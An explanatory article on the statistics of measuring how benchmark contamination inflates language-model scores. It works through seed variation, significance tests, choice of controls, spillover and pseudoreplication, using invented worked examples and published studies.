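# Testing whether benchmark contamination changed a model's score: statistics for small differences across repeated training runs

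## What a contamination experiment compares, and why one difference in scores is not enough

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, called items, with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmark contamination is the presence of these items or their answers in a model's training data. Developers of language models use benchmark scores to rank models and to choose between training methods, and both uses assume that the model was not trained on the items. But language models are trained on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web, where many benchmarks also appear. A model trained on an item may answer it from memory, and its score then overstates how well it would do on new questions of the same kind.

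Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, distinguish text contamination, where only the wording of the test items enters the training data, from ground-truth contamination, where the prompts and correct answers enter as well. To measure how each affects scores, they trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, from scratch. The control models were trained on 3.3 billion tokens (word fragments) of ordinary text, and the contaminated models on the same text plus the test material. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the control models averaged 9.07 points and the models trained with the answers averaged 11.45. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, the averages were 22.87 and 23.13.

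Subtraction gives 2.38 points for SQuAD and 0.26 for MMLU. Each figure is an estimate of score inflation, the part of a benchmark score that contamination causes, which some researchers call overestimation. Subtraction alone can't establish whether the 0.26 points came from the leak or from random variation between training runs. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, object that Jiang and colleagues compared averages of three runs without a significance test.

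### Presence, effect and size

Three questions are easy to confuse: whether the benchmark material was in the training data, whether it changed the model's score, and by how much.

Most work on contamination tries to find leaks, either by searching the training text for benchmark items or by probing a finished model for signs that it has seen them. Finding a leak shows that the items were present, but not how they affected the score. Singh (2026) points out in *LeakScale* that an item can appear in training without changing the model's behavior, while a short benchmark-specific association can change its answers and leave no obvious match in the text. Jiang and colleagues deleted the documents that the usual word-overlap definitions flag as contaminated, and in some cases the score stayed about the same after more than 30 percent of the tokens had been removed. Deleting that much text also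 changes other things about training, so the result is hard to interpret as a measure of contamination, but it suggests that word overlap is a poor guide to how much contamination affects the score.

Researchers who plant contaminating material in the training data already know it is there, so they test whether it changed the score and by how much. The size of the change matters as much as whether there was one. Singh built tasks whose correct answers depend on private information that the model cannot work out from the task, then trained models with and without that information. Exposure raised accuracy in all four combinations of model and task type, by 3.22 to 10.66 percentage points. If two models on a leaderboard are five points apart, a 3.22-point gain would not reverse their order, but a 10.66-point gain could.

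Each condition had one trained model, and Singh's paper states that the intervals around those estimates leave out the variation from retraining the same model.

### Two runs of the same recipe

Training a language model involves random choices, such as the model's initial weights (its adjustable numbers) and the order of the training data. A number called the training seed fixes these choices. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model with a slightly different score.

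In an invented example, a laboratory trains one control model and one contaminated model and tests both on a 500-item benchmark. The control model answers 305 items correctly (61.0 percent) and the contaminated model answers 310 (62.0 percent). Contamination may have caused this five-item, one-point gap, but one pair of models is not enough to tell, so the laboratory trains four more models of each kind, each with a new seed.

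| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control models | 61.0 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Contaminated models | 62.0 | 60.6 | 59.8 | 62.2 | 61.4 | 61.2 |

The control models' scores span 2.4 points, even though none of these models saw a leaked item. A laboratory that trained only one model of each kind could have gotten any of 25 pairings from this table. Across those pairings, the contaminated model scores anywhere from 3.6 points higher to 1.2 points lower than the control, and it scores lower in five of them. If scores from the same recipe follow a bell curve with the spread seen here, two runs of that recipe will differ by a point or more about 48 percent of the time, so a one-point gap between single runs is almost no evidence that contamination changed the score.

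Real models also vary from run to run, by amounts that differ a great deal between benchmarks. Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed that set their initial weights. The typical spread between them, averaged over the course of training, was 0.21 points on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion benchmark of about 10,000 items. It was 0.80 points on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and 2.15 on COPA, which has only 100 items. A change of seed alone would therefore often produce a one-point gap on COPA, but rarely on HellaSwag.

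Occasionally, a run also goes badly wrong. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied ten seeds at each of five model sizes, varying both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. Accuracy was mostly consistent, and the paper classed two of the 50 runs as outliers. But models of one size that differed only in seed agreed moderately on individual answers, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so models with similar total scores can differ considerably in which items they get right.

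Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe a worse case. They were fine-tuning a model (training an existing one further) to reason in Greek, and for weeks they had compared versions by their scores from single runs. When they trained one recipe with three seeds, the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they report that it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

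A model's score also depends on when training stops. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that ARC Challenge scores varied over a range of 1.7 points across the last 30 saved versions of 1-billion-parameter models.

### From ten scores to a p-value

In the laboratory's ten scores, the mean (the sum of the scores divided by their number) is 60.0 for the control models and 61.2 for the contaminated ones. The estimated score inflation is the difference between these means, 1.2 points.

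The standard deviation measures how far single runs typically fall from their mean. The control models' scores differ from their mean of 60.0 by 1.0, −0.6, 0.2, −1.4 and 0.8. The squares of these differences add up to 4.0. Dividing that by the number of runs minus one gives 1.0, and its square root is the standard deviation, 1.0 point. The contaminated models also have a standard deviation of 1.0 point.

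The mean of five runs varies less than a single run's score, because high and low scores partly cancel. The standard error measures how much the mean would vary if the laboratory repeated the whole set of five. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, here 1.0/√5, or 0.45 points. Both means are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is larger: √(0.45² + 0.45²), or 0.63 points. The observed difference of 1.2 points is about 1.9 standard errors.

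The usual way to judge whether that is a lot starts by supposing that contamination had no effect. This is the null hypothesis, and in the example it sets the true score inflation at 0 points. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least as large as the observed one, relative to the standard error, if the null hypothesis and all the other assumptions of the test held. A t-test, a common method for comparing the means of two small groups, gives p = 0.094 for the ten runs. This means that if the leak had no effect and the other assumptions held, about nine in a hundred such studies would still find a difference at least this large.

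Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is at or below 0.05, so the laboratory's result is not significant. This threshold has no deep justification. According to Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, the statistician Ronald Fisher first proposed a level like 0.05 to mark results worth further attention. In Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's stricter approach, the researcher sets the threshold before seeing the data, to limit how often a long series of tests leads to errors.

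Those errors are of two kinds. A false positive is a significant result when contamination had no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens in 5 percent of studies where the null hypothesis is true. A false negative is a nonsignificant result when the effect is real. Its rate depends on the size of the effect and the number of runs. If the leak adds 1.2 points and single runs vary as they do in the table, a study with five models of each kind will miss the effect about six times in ten. The study's power is its chance of detecting the effect, which here is about four in ten.

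The p-value of 0.094 is two-sided, meaning that it counts large gaps in either direction. A one-sided test counts only gaps in which the contaminated models score higher, and on the same ten scores it gives 0.047, just under the threshold. A laboratory must choose between the two tests before seeing the scores, because otherwise it can pick the one that gives the result it wants. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, accept a one-sided test when the question is one-sided, provided that the researchers say so and explain why. The question about contamination is not always one-sided, because leaked material can also lower a score. When Jiang and colleagues put 20 copies of the test data into training, some scores dropped below those of the control models. A researcher who would want to know about a drop needs the two-sided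 test.

A confidence interval shows how large an effect may be. For the laboratory, the 95 percent interval runs from −0.3 to 2.7 points. Testing any score inflation inside that range as the null hypothesis, instead of zero, would give a two-sided p-value above 0.05. The "95 percent" describes the method rather than this particular interval. If the assumptions hold, 95 percent of the intervals the method produces over many repeated studies contain the true effect. The interval is more useful than the verdict "not significant" to anyone deciding whether to trust the benchmark, because it shows that the data are compatible with both no inflation and inflation of two and a half points.

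### What a p-value is not

The calculation of a p-value assumes that chance alone was at work, so p = 0.094 does not mean there is a 9.4 percent probability that the result is due to chance. Greenland and colleagues call this tempting misreading completely backwards. The American Statistical Association also rejected it in 2016, along with the idea that a p-value is the probability that a hypothesis is true, in principles reproduced in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016).

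Suppose one team plants a hundred copies of every benchmark question and its answer in the training data, and another plants a single copy of the benchmark's title page. Both obtain p = 0.04. The second result is more likely to be a fluke because there was much less reason to expect an effect, and the p-value calculation does not take that into account.

Experts also make this mistake. Lytsy and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret these statistics, with more than 15,000 participants. In one study, statisticians and epidemiologists judged whether a significant result proves a hypothesis and whether it gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. It does neither, and 12.5 percent of them answered both questions correctly.

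A p-value also does not measure the size of an effect. With enough runs, an inflation of a tenth of a point will produce a tiny p-value. A p-value above 0.05 does not establish that contamination was harmless, as the laboratory's interval shows. And a small p-value does not establish that the leak caused the difference, because the calculation depends on all the researchers' assumptions about how the scores arose. If the contaminated models also trained for longer, or if the team tried a dozen benchmarks and published the one with the smallest p-value, the p-value can be small even when contamination did not inflate the scores.

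Anyone who runs or judges such a study therefore has four tasks, in order. The first is to choose the control, because no statistical test can correct for other differences between the models besides the leak. The second is to identify what makes scores vary when nothing of interest has changed, because this determines what counts as a separate observation and what the standard error has to include. The third is to run the test. Researchers also use the test's formulas to calculate how many runs they need to detect an inflation worth caring about, so they have to understand the test before training starts. The last task is to decide what the estimate, its interval and its p-value together allow anyone to conclude about the benchmark score.

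## Choosing the control and the quantity to estimate

Nobody can observe the score that a contaminated model would have had without the leak, so a study has to estimate it from other models, other items, or the same model at an earlier time. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) sets out the assumptions that some of these comparisons require when they are used for a related problem, measuring how strongly a model memorizes its training text. The choice of comparison matters because the same runs can yield several different numbers, and only some of them measure how much the leak inflated the published score.

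### Four contrasts from one set of runs

Suppose the laboratory from the previous section leaked only half of its 500 items, chosen at random, and that all its runs continued training from one saved model, the starting checkpoint. Suppose it also trained a third group of models on practice questions of the same kind as the benchmark's, with none of the benchmark's own items among them. Its mean scores, again invented, are these:

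| | Leaked half | Unleaked half | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint (B) | 55.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 |
| Control models (K) | 61.0 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| Models given related material (R) | 61.3 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| Contaminated models (C) | 63.0 | 59.4 | 61.2 |

C(L) is the contaminated models' score on the leaked items, C(U) is their score on the unleaked items, and C(all) is their score on the whole benchmark. The other rows use the same notation. These scores give four contrasts.

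| Contrast | Formula | Result | Rival explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated against control | C(all) − K(all) | 1.2 | The recipe produces this score anyway |
| Contaminated against related material | C(all) − R(all) | 0.9 | Any practice on such questions helps |
| Leaked against unleaked items | C(L) − C(U) | 3.6 | This run is better or worse on everything |
| Difference in differences | [C(L) − B(L)] − [C(U) − B(U)] | 2.6 | The leaked items were easier to begin with |

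The first contrast directly estimates score inflation but does not identify its cause. A model trained on 250 arithmetic problems with their answers may have memorized those problems, or it may have become better at arithmetic problems in general. The control models were not trained on these problems, so comparing against them cannot separate the two effects.

In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) trained small models on four mixtures of 1,200 records each: unrelated instructions, arithmetic practice that shared no item with the test, the same practice plus the exact wording of half the test items, and the same practice plus paraphrases of that half. They decided beforehand to compare the two leaked mixtures with the arithmetic practice instead of the unrelated instructions, which separates the effect of the leaked items from the effect of practice. The right baseline depends on the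 benchmark's purpose. If developers may legitimately train on similar questions, the gain from practice is not inflation, and the study should subtract it by using the practice baseline. If the benchmark is supposed to measure ability without such practice, that gain is part of the inflation, and the study should compare against the unrelated instructions.

Comparing leaked with unleaked items needs only one model, so the effect of a lucky seed or a longer training run cancels out if it helps both sets equally. The leaked items could still have been easier. Lesci and colleagues show that the comparison is unbiased if the items the model trains on are chosen at random, but a random split can still put more of the easier items in one set. At an accuracy of 60 percent, two random halves of a 500-item benchmark typically differ by about 4.4 points without any leak, which is more than the 3.6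 points in the table.

Researchers who study a finished model cannot randomly assign items to its training data, so they have to look for comparable ones. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) pairs each task in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with another bug fix from the same project, matched on date, length of the bug report and complexity of the fix. This matching removes only the differences that the researchers measured.

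Difference in differences deals with unequal difficulty by subtracting each group's starting score from its final score. In one of Opoku and Banahene's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 46 to 61 percent on 100 leaked items and from 49 to 40 percent on 100 unleaked ones. The 15-point gain on the leaked items doesn't account for the fine-tuning having made the model worse at arithmetic in general. Without the leak, the score on those items presumably would have fallen too. The difference in differences, 15 − (−9), is 24 points.

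The method's main assumption, which economists call parallel trends, is that without the leak, both groups of items would have changed by the same amount. Lesci and colleagues point out that this is a weaker requirement than random assignment, since the groups may start at different levels. The assumption can still fail, for example if the model nearly always gets the leaked items right, because their scores then have less room to rise than the others. The method also assumes that the leak had no effect before the first measurement, which is safe as long as the starting checkpoint predates the leak.

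### Spillover

Leaked items can change a model's score on items that did not leak, because the model may learn the benchmark's format or a method that solves many of its questions. This spillover affects the contrasts in opposite ways.

Let *d* be the effect of the leak on leaked items, *s* its effect on unleaked items, and *p* the share of items that leaked. Leaving chance aside, the first contrast estimates *pd* + (1 − *p*)*s*. This correctly counts spillover as inflation, because the published score includes the unleaked items. The second contrast subtracts from this any gain that related practice would also have produced. The third and fourth are meant to estimate *d* − *s*, so positive spillover makes them underestimate the leak's effect. In the laboratory's table, *d* is 63.0 − 61.0 = 2.0 and *s* is 59.4 − 59.0 = 0.4. The whole-benchmark inflation is therefore 1.2 points, while a perfect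 comparison of leaked with unleaked items would give 1.6.

Spillover can be as large as the direct effect. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3 on one half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 points on each half, so comparing leaked with unleaked items would have shown no effect. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, training on exact copies raised accuracy by 17 points on the leaked half and 9 on the unleaked half. The difference in differences would be 8 points, while the benchmark score rose by about 13. Training on reworded equivalents of the MBPP tasks raised accuracy by 2 points on the leaked half and 7 on the unleaked half, so the difference in differences would be negative even though the benchmark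 score rose.

Some of those gains may have come from something other than the test items. The training records included worked solutions by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a better teacher model produced larger gains. Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned on the training documents that an automatic measure rated most similar to the MuSR items, excluding duplicates. Accuracy barely changed, which suggests that not just any similar text would have produced the gains. But this result comes from one benchmark, and documents that score as similar are not necessarily good practice for the task. To rule out the teacher's influence, researchers should include worked solutions from the same teacher in the related-material arm.

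Opoku and Banahene encountered spillover in their four-mixture experiment, which measured how much better a model did on the original wording of a question than on fresh rewordings. In a small Qwen model, the exact leak raised this advantage by 4.3 points over the related-practice arm, although the interval included zero. Within the contaminated models, the advantage was only 1.8 points larger on leaked items than on unleaked ones. The corresponding figures for the second model, SmolLM2, were 2.0 and −0.5 points. These small differences are imprecise, with only 60 items in each half, but the researchers had identified the risk of spillover before training and had already demoted the within-model comparison to a diagnostic.

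A difference in differences can also be large because the model got worse on the unleaked items. In the same paper, OLMo-2-1B lost 34 points on its unleaked items in a run whose difference in differences was 50 points, so it gained only about 16 points on the leaked items. Most of the 50 points arose because the leak protected those items from the drop that fine-tuning caused elsewhere. That is a real effect of the leak under this training recipe, but it doesn't mean that contamination raised the score 50 points above its starting value.

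A study needs control runs to measure spillover, which it can estimate directly as C(U) − K(U). Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, require a similar check before unleaked items are treated as unaffected by the leak. They compare the whole distribution of scores on those items between clean and contaminated runs, and reject the no-spillover assumption if the two distributions differ too much.

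### When the gap appears without the leak

The laboratory's difference in differences was 2.6 points, but *d* − *s* was only 1.6. The control models account for the missing point. They rose by 5.5 points on the items labeled "leaked" and by 4.5 on the rest, though for them the label meant nothing. Ordinary training had widened the gap between the two groups, a change known as baseline drift. Subtracting the control models' gap removes it:

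D = [C(L) − C(U)] − [K(L) − K(U)]

For the laboratory, D is 3.6 − 2.0 = 1.6. Since both kinds of run began at the same checkpoint, the starting scores cancel, and D equals the contaminated models' difference in differences minus the control models' (2.6 − 1.0). D requires only that the control runs show how the gap between the two groups of items would have developed without the leak, so the groups no longer need to have parallel trends.

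Shihab and colleagues designed their injection study to estimate this quantity. They continued training pythia-160m, a small language model, for 400 steps on ordinary text mixed with four copies each of 200 items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. They held out another 200 SQuAD items. They did this with five training seeds, and for each seed they also trained a control run from the same checkpoint, with the same ordinary text in the same order and for the same number of steps. The leak took four forms: the exact question and answer, a paraphrase, a version with shuffled word order, and the answer alone.

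The outcome was a likelihood score, based on the probability the model assigns to an item's text, with gaps in standardized units. In the answer-only condition, the contaminated models showed a gap of 0.19 between injected and held-out items. The control runs had a gap of about the same size. Without them, a study could have reported the 0.19 as a weak effect of leaked answers. The five paired values of D were −0.02, −0.08, 0.10, −0.04 and −0.02, which average −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.07. The control runs can't separate how much of the 0.19 came from the choice of items and how much from the extra training, but estimating the leak's effect doesn't require this, because subtracting the control gap removes both.

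The same procedure detected effects from stronger leaks, with D averaging 1.01 for exact copies, 0.70 for paraphrases and 0.44 for shuffled text, so the answer-only result does not mean the method was unable to detect contamination. That result applies to 200 items and four copies, and a higher dose of answers might have had a detectable effect. The ranking of the four forms is also less certain than the averages suggest. It loses significance after correction for multiple comparisons, and the paraphrase arm received a smaller dose because only 138 items had a usable paraphrase.

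None of these figures is measured in benchmark points. A model can assign a text higher probability without answering more questions correctly. Opoku and Banahene saw this in Phi-3-mini, which assigned higher probability to its chosen answers when science questions appeared in their published wording than when they were reworded (uncorrected p = 0.017), while its accuracy on the two wordings differed by 0.3 points. The injection study is good evidence about drift and how control runs expose it, but measuring score inflation requires applying the same formula to accuracy.

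### Checking the leak and checking the procedure

A null result is hard to interpret without knowing whether the model learned the leaked material. Researchers in other fields use a manipulation check, a separate test of whether the treatment worked. Opoku and Banahene specified one in advance for an experiment on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. They leaked 100 items to StableLM-2, a 1.6-billion-parameter model, to find out whether the benefit would carry over to rewordings. Before looking at the rewordings, they required a difference in differences of at least +0.05 (5 points) on the leaked wording.

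The check came out at −0.220. Accuracy on the leaked items fell from 46 to 28 percent, while accuracy on the unleaked items rose by 4 points. This happened because the training and scoring formats differed. Each training record listed the options and ended with the letter of the correct one, but the scoring program ranked the options by how probable the model found their text, without showing it the list. Training had taught the model to favor whichever option came first, and it picked that option on 68 percent of the leaked items, against 19 percent of the unleaked ones. Meanwhile, its training loss had dropped from 1.01 to 0.16, which is usually a sign of learning. In a follow-up run, which broke their own rule against further ARC studies, the researchers replaced the letter with the text of the correct answer, and the check came out at +0.490.

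A study of score inflation cannot copy this check unchanged. Opoku and Banahene were studying the rewordings and used the score on the leaked wording only as a preliminary check. If the score on the leaked wording is itself the outcome, discarding runs in which it fails to rise guarantees that contamination appears to raise scores. The fall to 28 percent would then be a legitimate finding about one format of leak under one scoring rule. Such a study can instead add a separate arm with a heavy dose of contamination in a format that the scoring program can give credit for. If even that arm shows no gain, the setup could not have detected inflation, and a null result in the main arm is little evidence that contamination had no effect.

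The opposite danger is that a procedure produces differences when contamination has had no effect. To test for this, Opoku and Banahene repeated their ARC fine-tuning with 1,000 records of background material and no leaked items, and analyzed the results as if the usual half had leaked. The differences in differences for the original wording and two kinds of rewording were −0.010, +0.020 and −0.008, all within the limit of 0.05 they had set beforehand. With the leak, the corresponding effects were +0.490, +0.510 and +0.238, so drift cannot explain them.

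This was a single run, and its interval for the original wording ran from −0.12 to +0.10. Drift within that interval would be small next to a 49-point effect, but it could account for all of an estimated inflation of one or two points. A laboratory measuring effects that small needs a control run with every seed, as in the injection study.

A no-leak run on background text shows the general effect of fine-tuning, but not the effect of training on the benchmark's own kind of question. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) includes a control for the second effect. It reanalyzes the answers of Llama-2-7B models that other researchers had fine-tuned under known conditions, including two trained only on a benchmark's official training split, the questions its makers release for practice. The outcome was accuracy on the original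 items minus accuracy on paraphrases, less the same gap in the model before fine-tuning. It averaged −0.012 for the two models trained only on the training split and +0.187 for eight models trained on the test set.

Without the final subtraction, every clean model would have looked contaminated on HellaSwag, the sentence-completion benchmark. Paraphrasing had made the items harder, so clean models scored about 21 points higher on the original wording.

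The control group has only two models, though its contrast with the leaked condition is large. Using the gap between originals and paraphrases as the outcome is a more serious limitation, because the gap would not change if practice on the training split raised accuracy equally on both. The value of −0.012 therefore shows that practice gave no special advantage on the published wording, but it doesn't show how much practice raised the score. The same problem applies to leaked items. Across four models that Opoku and Banahene contaminated, the leak added about 25 points on the wording the models had seen and 19 on paraphrases they had not, so a measure based on the gap would capture only about 6 of the 25 points. Researchers who want to estimate the inflation of the published score should therefore compare contaminated and control runs on the published items, and use the paraphrase gap as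 evidence about the cause of the inflation.

### What both arms must share

Whichever contrast a study uses, anything else that differs between the contaminated and control runs becomes part of the estimate. The following should be equal:

- Training tokens. If leaked text comes on top of the ordinary text, the contaminated model trains on more. The control needs filler of the same length, and the choice between unrelated and related filler decides which of the first two contrasts the study estimates.
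- Training steps. Scores move between saved versions of one run, so both arms should stop at a step fixed in advance. Picking each arm's best version afterward adds a difference of its own.
- Schedule. Lesci and colleagues found that memorization depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and on when in training the model meets a text. Both arms need the same learning rates throughout and the same order of background data.
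- Initial checkpoint. The starting model may have seen the benchmark already. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5 percent of the ZebraLogic logic-puzzle test in data used to train Olmo 3. With a shared checkpoint the comparison still measures the effect of additional exposure, but not the effect of going from none to some.
- Decoding, meaning the prompt, the sampling settings and the limit on answer length. A limit of 320 tokens cut off about 41 percent of one Qwen model's answers in Opoku and Banahene's audit. Its score rose from 47.5 to 69.5 percent when they raised the limit to 768 and accepted the answer format that the model preferred.
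- Scoring. The same audit put Phi-3-mini at 59.5 percent on ARC when the program compared the probabilities of the options, and at 88.0 percent when it read the letter that the model wrote.

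## Where the variation comes from and what counts as one observation

A laboratory that matches its two arms in all these respects and then repeats the whole experiment will still get a different estimate of score inflation. The variation has three sources, which are training seeds, item sampling and random decoding. Different training seeds produce different models. Item sampling matters because a benchmark contains only some of the questions it could have contained, and the gap between two models would be different on another set. Random decoding matters because many evaluation programs draw each word fragment of an answer at random, in proportion to the probability the model gives it, so the same model may get a question right once and wrong the next time. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable fragment, removes nearly all of this decoding variation.

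On a small benchmark, random decoding can change a model's score by several points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine trained models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed for generating answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on two contests of 30 and 40 questions. The 15-point figure is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, since independent answers to 30 questions cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. But each question in the smaller contest is worth 3.3 points, so two or three lucky answers can change a ranking. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs. Decoding settings also affect the amount of variation. On a fixed set of 600 math questions, *Self-Repulsive Sampling for Diffusion Language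 Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 1.08 points across five decoding seeds, which fell to 0.23 when the method used twice as many model evaluations.

### The variance of the average difference

Suppose a laboratory trains *S* pairs of runs, each pair sharing a seed, and tests every model on the same *n* items. For each pair and each item, it subtracts the control model's result from the contaminated model's. This gives a table of *S* × *n* differences, and their mean is the estimated score inflation. The variance of that mean (the square of its standard error) has three parts:

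V(run)/*S* + V(item)/*n* + V(residual)/(*S* × *n*)

V(run), the run variance, describes how much the inflation varies from one pair of runs to another, and it shrinks only when the laboratory trains more pairs. The spread of raw scores is an imperfect guide to it because it concerns differences. If the two runs in a pair were unrelated, the standard deviation of their difference would be about 1.4 times that of a single score. Sharing a seed can reduce it. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three 3-billion-parameter baseline models averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points, and first training on an artificial bracket language added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 points and the gains one of 0.12, whereas unrelated pairs would have given about 0.36. On a grammar benchmark, however, the difference ranged from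 −0.3 to +0.9 over the same three seeds, so a laboratory has to measure the spread of its own differences.

V(item), the item variance, measures how much the effect of the leak varies from item to item. Suppose contamination turns 3 percent of the items from always wrong to always right, turns 1 percent the other way and leaves the rest unchanged. The average inflation is 2 points, but the effect on a single item is +100, −100 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Only more items can reduce this part of the uncertainty, because each new seed produces another pair of models that answers the same items.

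V(residual) is the variation that the other two terms don't account for. One contaminated model may learn a particular item that another does not, and random decoding adds further variation. Each combination of a pair and an item has an independent draw of this variation, so the formula divides V(residual) by the number of pairs times the number of items. Generating several answers per item further reduces the part due to decoding but leaves the rest of the formula unchanged.

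With 1,000 items, a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.8 points and an item-level standard deviation of 20 points, and if the residual is small enough to ignore, five pairs of runs give a variance of 0.8²/5 + 20²/1,000 = 0.128 + 0.4 = 0.528. The standard error is the square root of this, about 0.73 points. Using 50 pairs takes ten times the training and reduces the standard error by only about 12 percent, to 0.64. With 1,000 items, no number of seeds can bring it below 0.63. Testing 4,000 items with the original five pairs would reduce it to 0.48.

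The residual often needs no separate estimate. If a laboratory computes one benchmark-wide difference per pair, the standard deviation of those differences already includes the residual, because each difference is an average over the *n* items. The observed variance of the items' average effects includes it too. Adding both observed variances to the formula therefore counts the residual twice and makes the standard error somewhat too large, which makes the test conservative.

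### When item error belongs in the total

Someone who wants to know how much a leak raised scores on this benchmark already has every item that matters and can drop the item term. Someone who claims that such leaks raise scores on questions of this kind has to keep it, because a different set of questions would have given a different answer. The example gives very different standard errors for the two claims:

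| Pairs of runs | Claim about such questions in general | Claim about these 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 0.64 | 0.11 |

The t-test on the laboratory's original ten scores used only the spread between runs, so its p-value of 0.094 applies only to the 500 items on the benchmark. A claim about such questions in general must also account for how much the effect varies between items. If the effects on these items also have a standard deviation of 20 points, this variation adds 20²/500 = 0.8 to the squared standard error, which was 0.4. The standard error rises from 0.63 to 1.10 points, so the estimated inflation of 1.2 points is 1.1 standard errors from zero instead of 1.9.

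Some studies test only part of a benchmark to save money. Opoku and Banahene drew 200 of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. For a claim about the full benchmark, they multiplied the item variance by the share of items they left out, 1 − 200/1,319, or 0.85. This lowered the standard error by about 8 percent. If they had tested every item, the factor would have been zero.

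A comparison of leaked with unleaked items has to include item error even when the benchmark is fixed, because another random split of the same benchmark would have given a different result. Subtracting the control models' score on the whole benchmark from the contaminated models' score avoids this error, because both groups of models answer the same questions.

### One training run is one observation

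In a contamination study, each training run either includes the leaked benchmark items or doesn't, so one observation is one independent training run. A laboratory can learn a great deal about one contaminated model from a thousand of its answers, but very little about what would have happened with another seed. Treating those answers as a thousand independent tests of the leak's effect is called pseudoreplication.

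Suppose a laboratory trains one model with the leaked benchmark data and one without, has each answer the benchmark 20 times with random decoding, and compares the two sets of 20 scores with a t-test. If random decoding gives each model's scores a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/20), or 0.16 points, so a gap of 0.8 points is five standard errors and looks overwhelming. But if the difference between two training runs has a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a leak with no effect would still produce a gap at least that large in about one study out of three. The 20 repetitions show that these two models differ, but not that the leak caused the difference, because the models also came from separate training runs.

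Using the questions as observations has the same flaw. A test across 1,000 items can establish that one model would beat another on such questions, but it can't measure run-to-run variation when there is only one model per condition, as in Singh's study. Opoku and Banahene avoided this by deciding, before training the models for their four-mixture experiment, to treat each trained run as one observation. They averaged over all the questions to get one number per run and compared the conditions using ten seeds each.

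Training often has several stages, and repeating only the last one misses variation that comes from the earlier ones. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) compares three models on a language-understanding benchmark that requires further fine-tuning, and repeats that fine-tuning with a second seed. The paper notes that this measures variability in the final fine-tuning and adds no independent pretraining runs. How much variation is missed depends on the stages. *GSLM2* (2026) describes speech models built in two steps: first an encoder learns to represent sound, then a language model is trained on the encoder's output. The encoder accounted for roughly 67 to 98 percent of the training variance, depending on the benchmark. If those shares are right, repeating only the second step would capture between 14 and 57 percent of the true standard deviation. The shares are approximate because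 the calculation extends a residual variance measured at one layer of one encoder to all the others.

In a contamination study, each observation requires repeating every step from the point where the leak enters. If the leak is in the pretraining data, each observation requires a new pretraining run. If the laboratory leaks the items while fine-tuning a public checkpoint, each new fine-tuning run counts as an observation, but the result shows the effect only for that checkpoint. Testing whether other checkpoints respond the same way requires several starting models.

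### How much real training runs vary

The ten models that Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 are still a useful reference because each was pretrained in full on the same data in the same order. The table compares the variation between seeds with the item-sampling error of a single model's score, which is the half-width of the paper's 95 percent interval divided by 1.96.

| Benchmark | Items | Standard deviation across seeds | Item-sampling standard error |
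|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,165 | 0.80 | 1.40 |
| COPA | 100 | 2.15 | 4.23 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| MMLU, choosing a letter | 14,042 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| MMLU, ranking the answer texts | 14,042 | 0.22 | 0.40 |

Madaan and colleagues observe that the variation between seeds is generally well below the 95 percent interval. That comparison makes the seed variation look relatively small, because the half-width of such an interval is about two standard errors. When the standard deviation between seeds is compared with one standard error, it is the larger of the two in five of their 14 benchmark settings.

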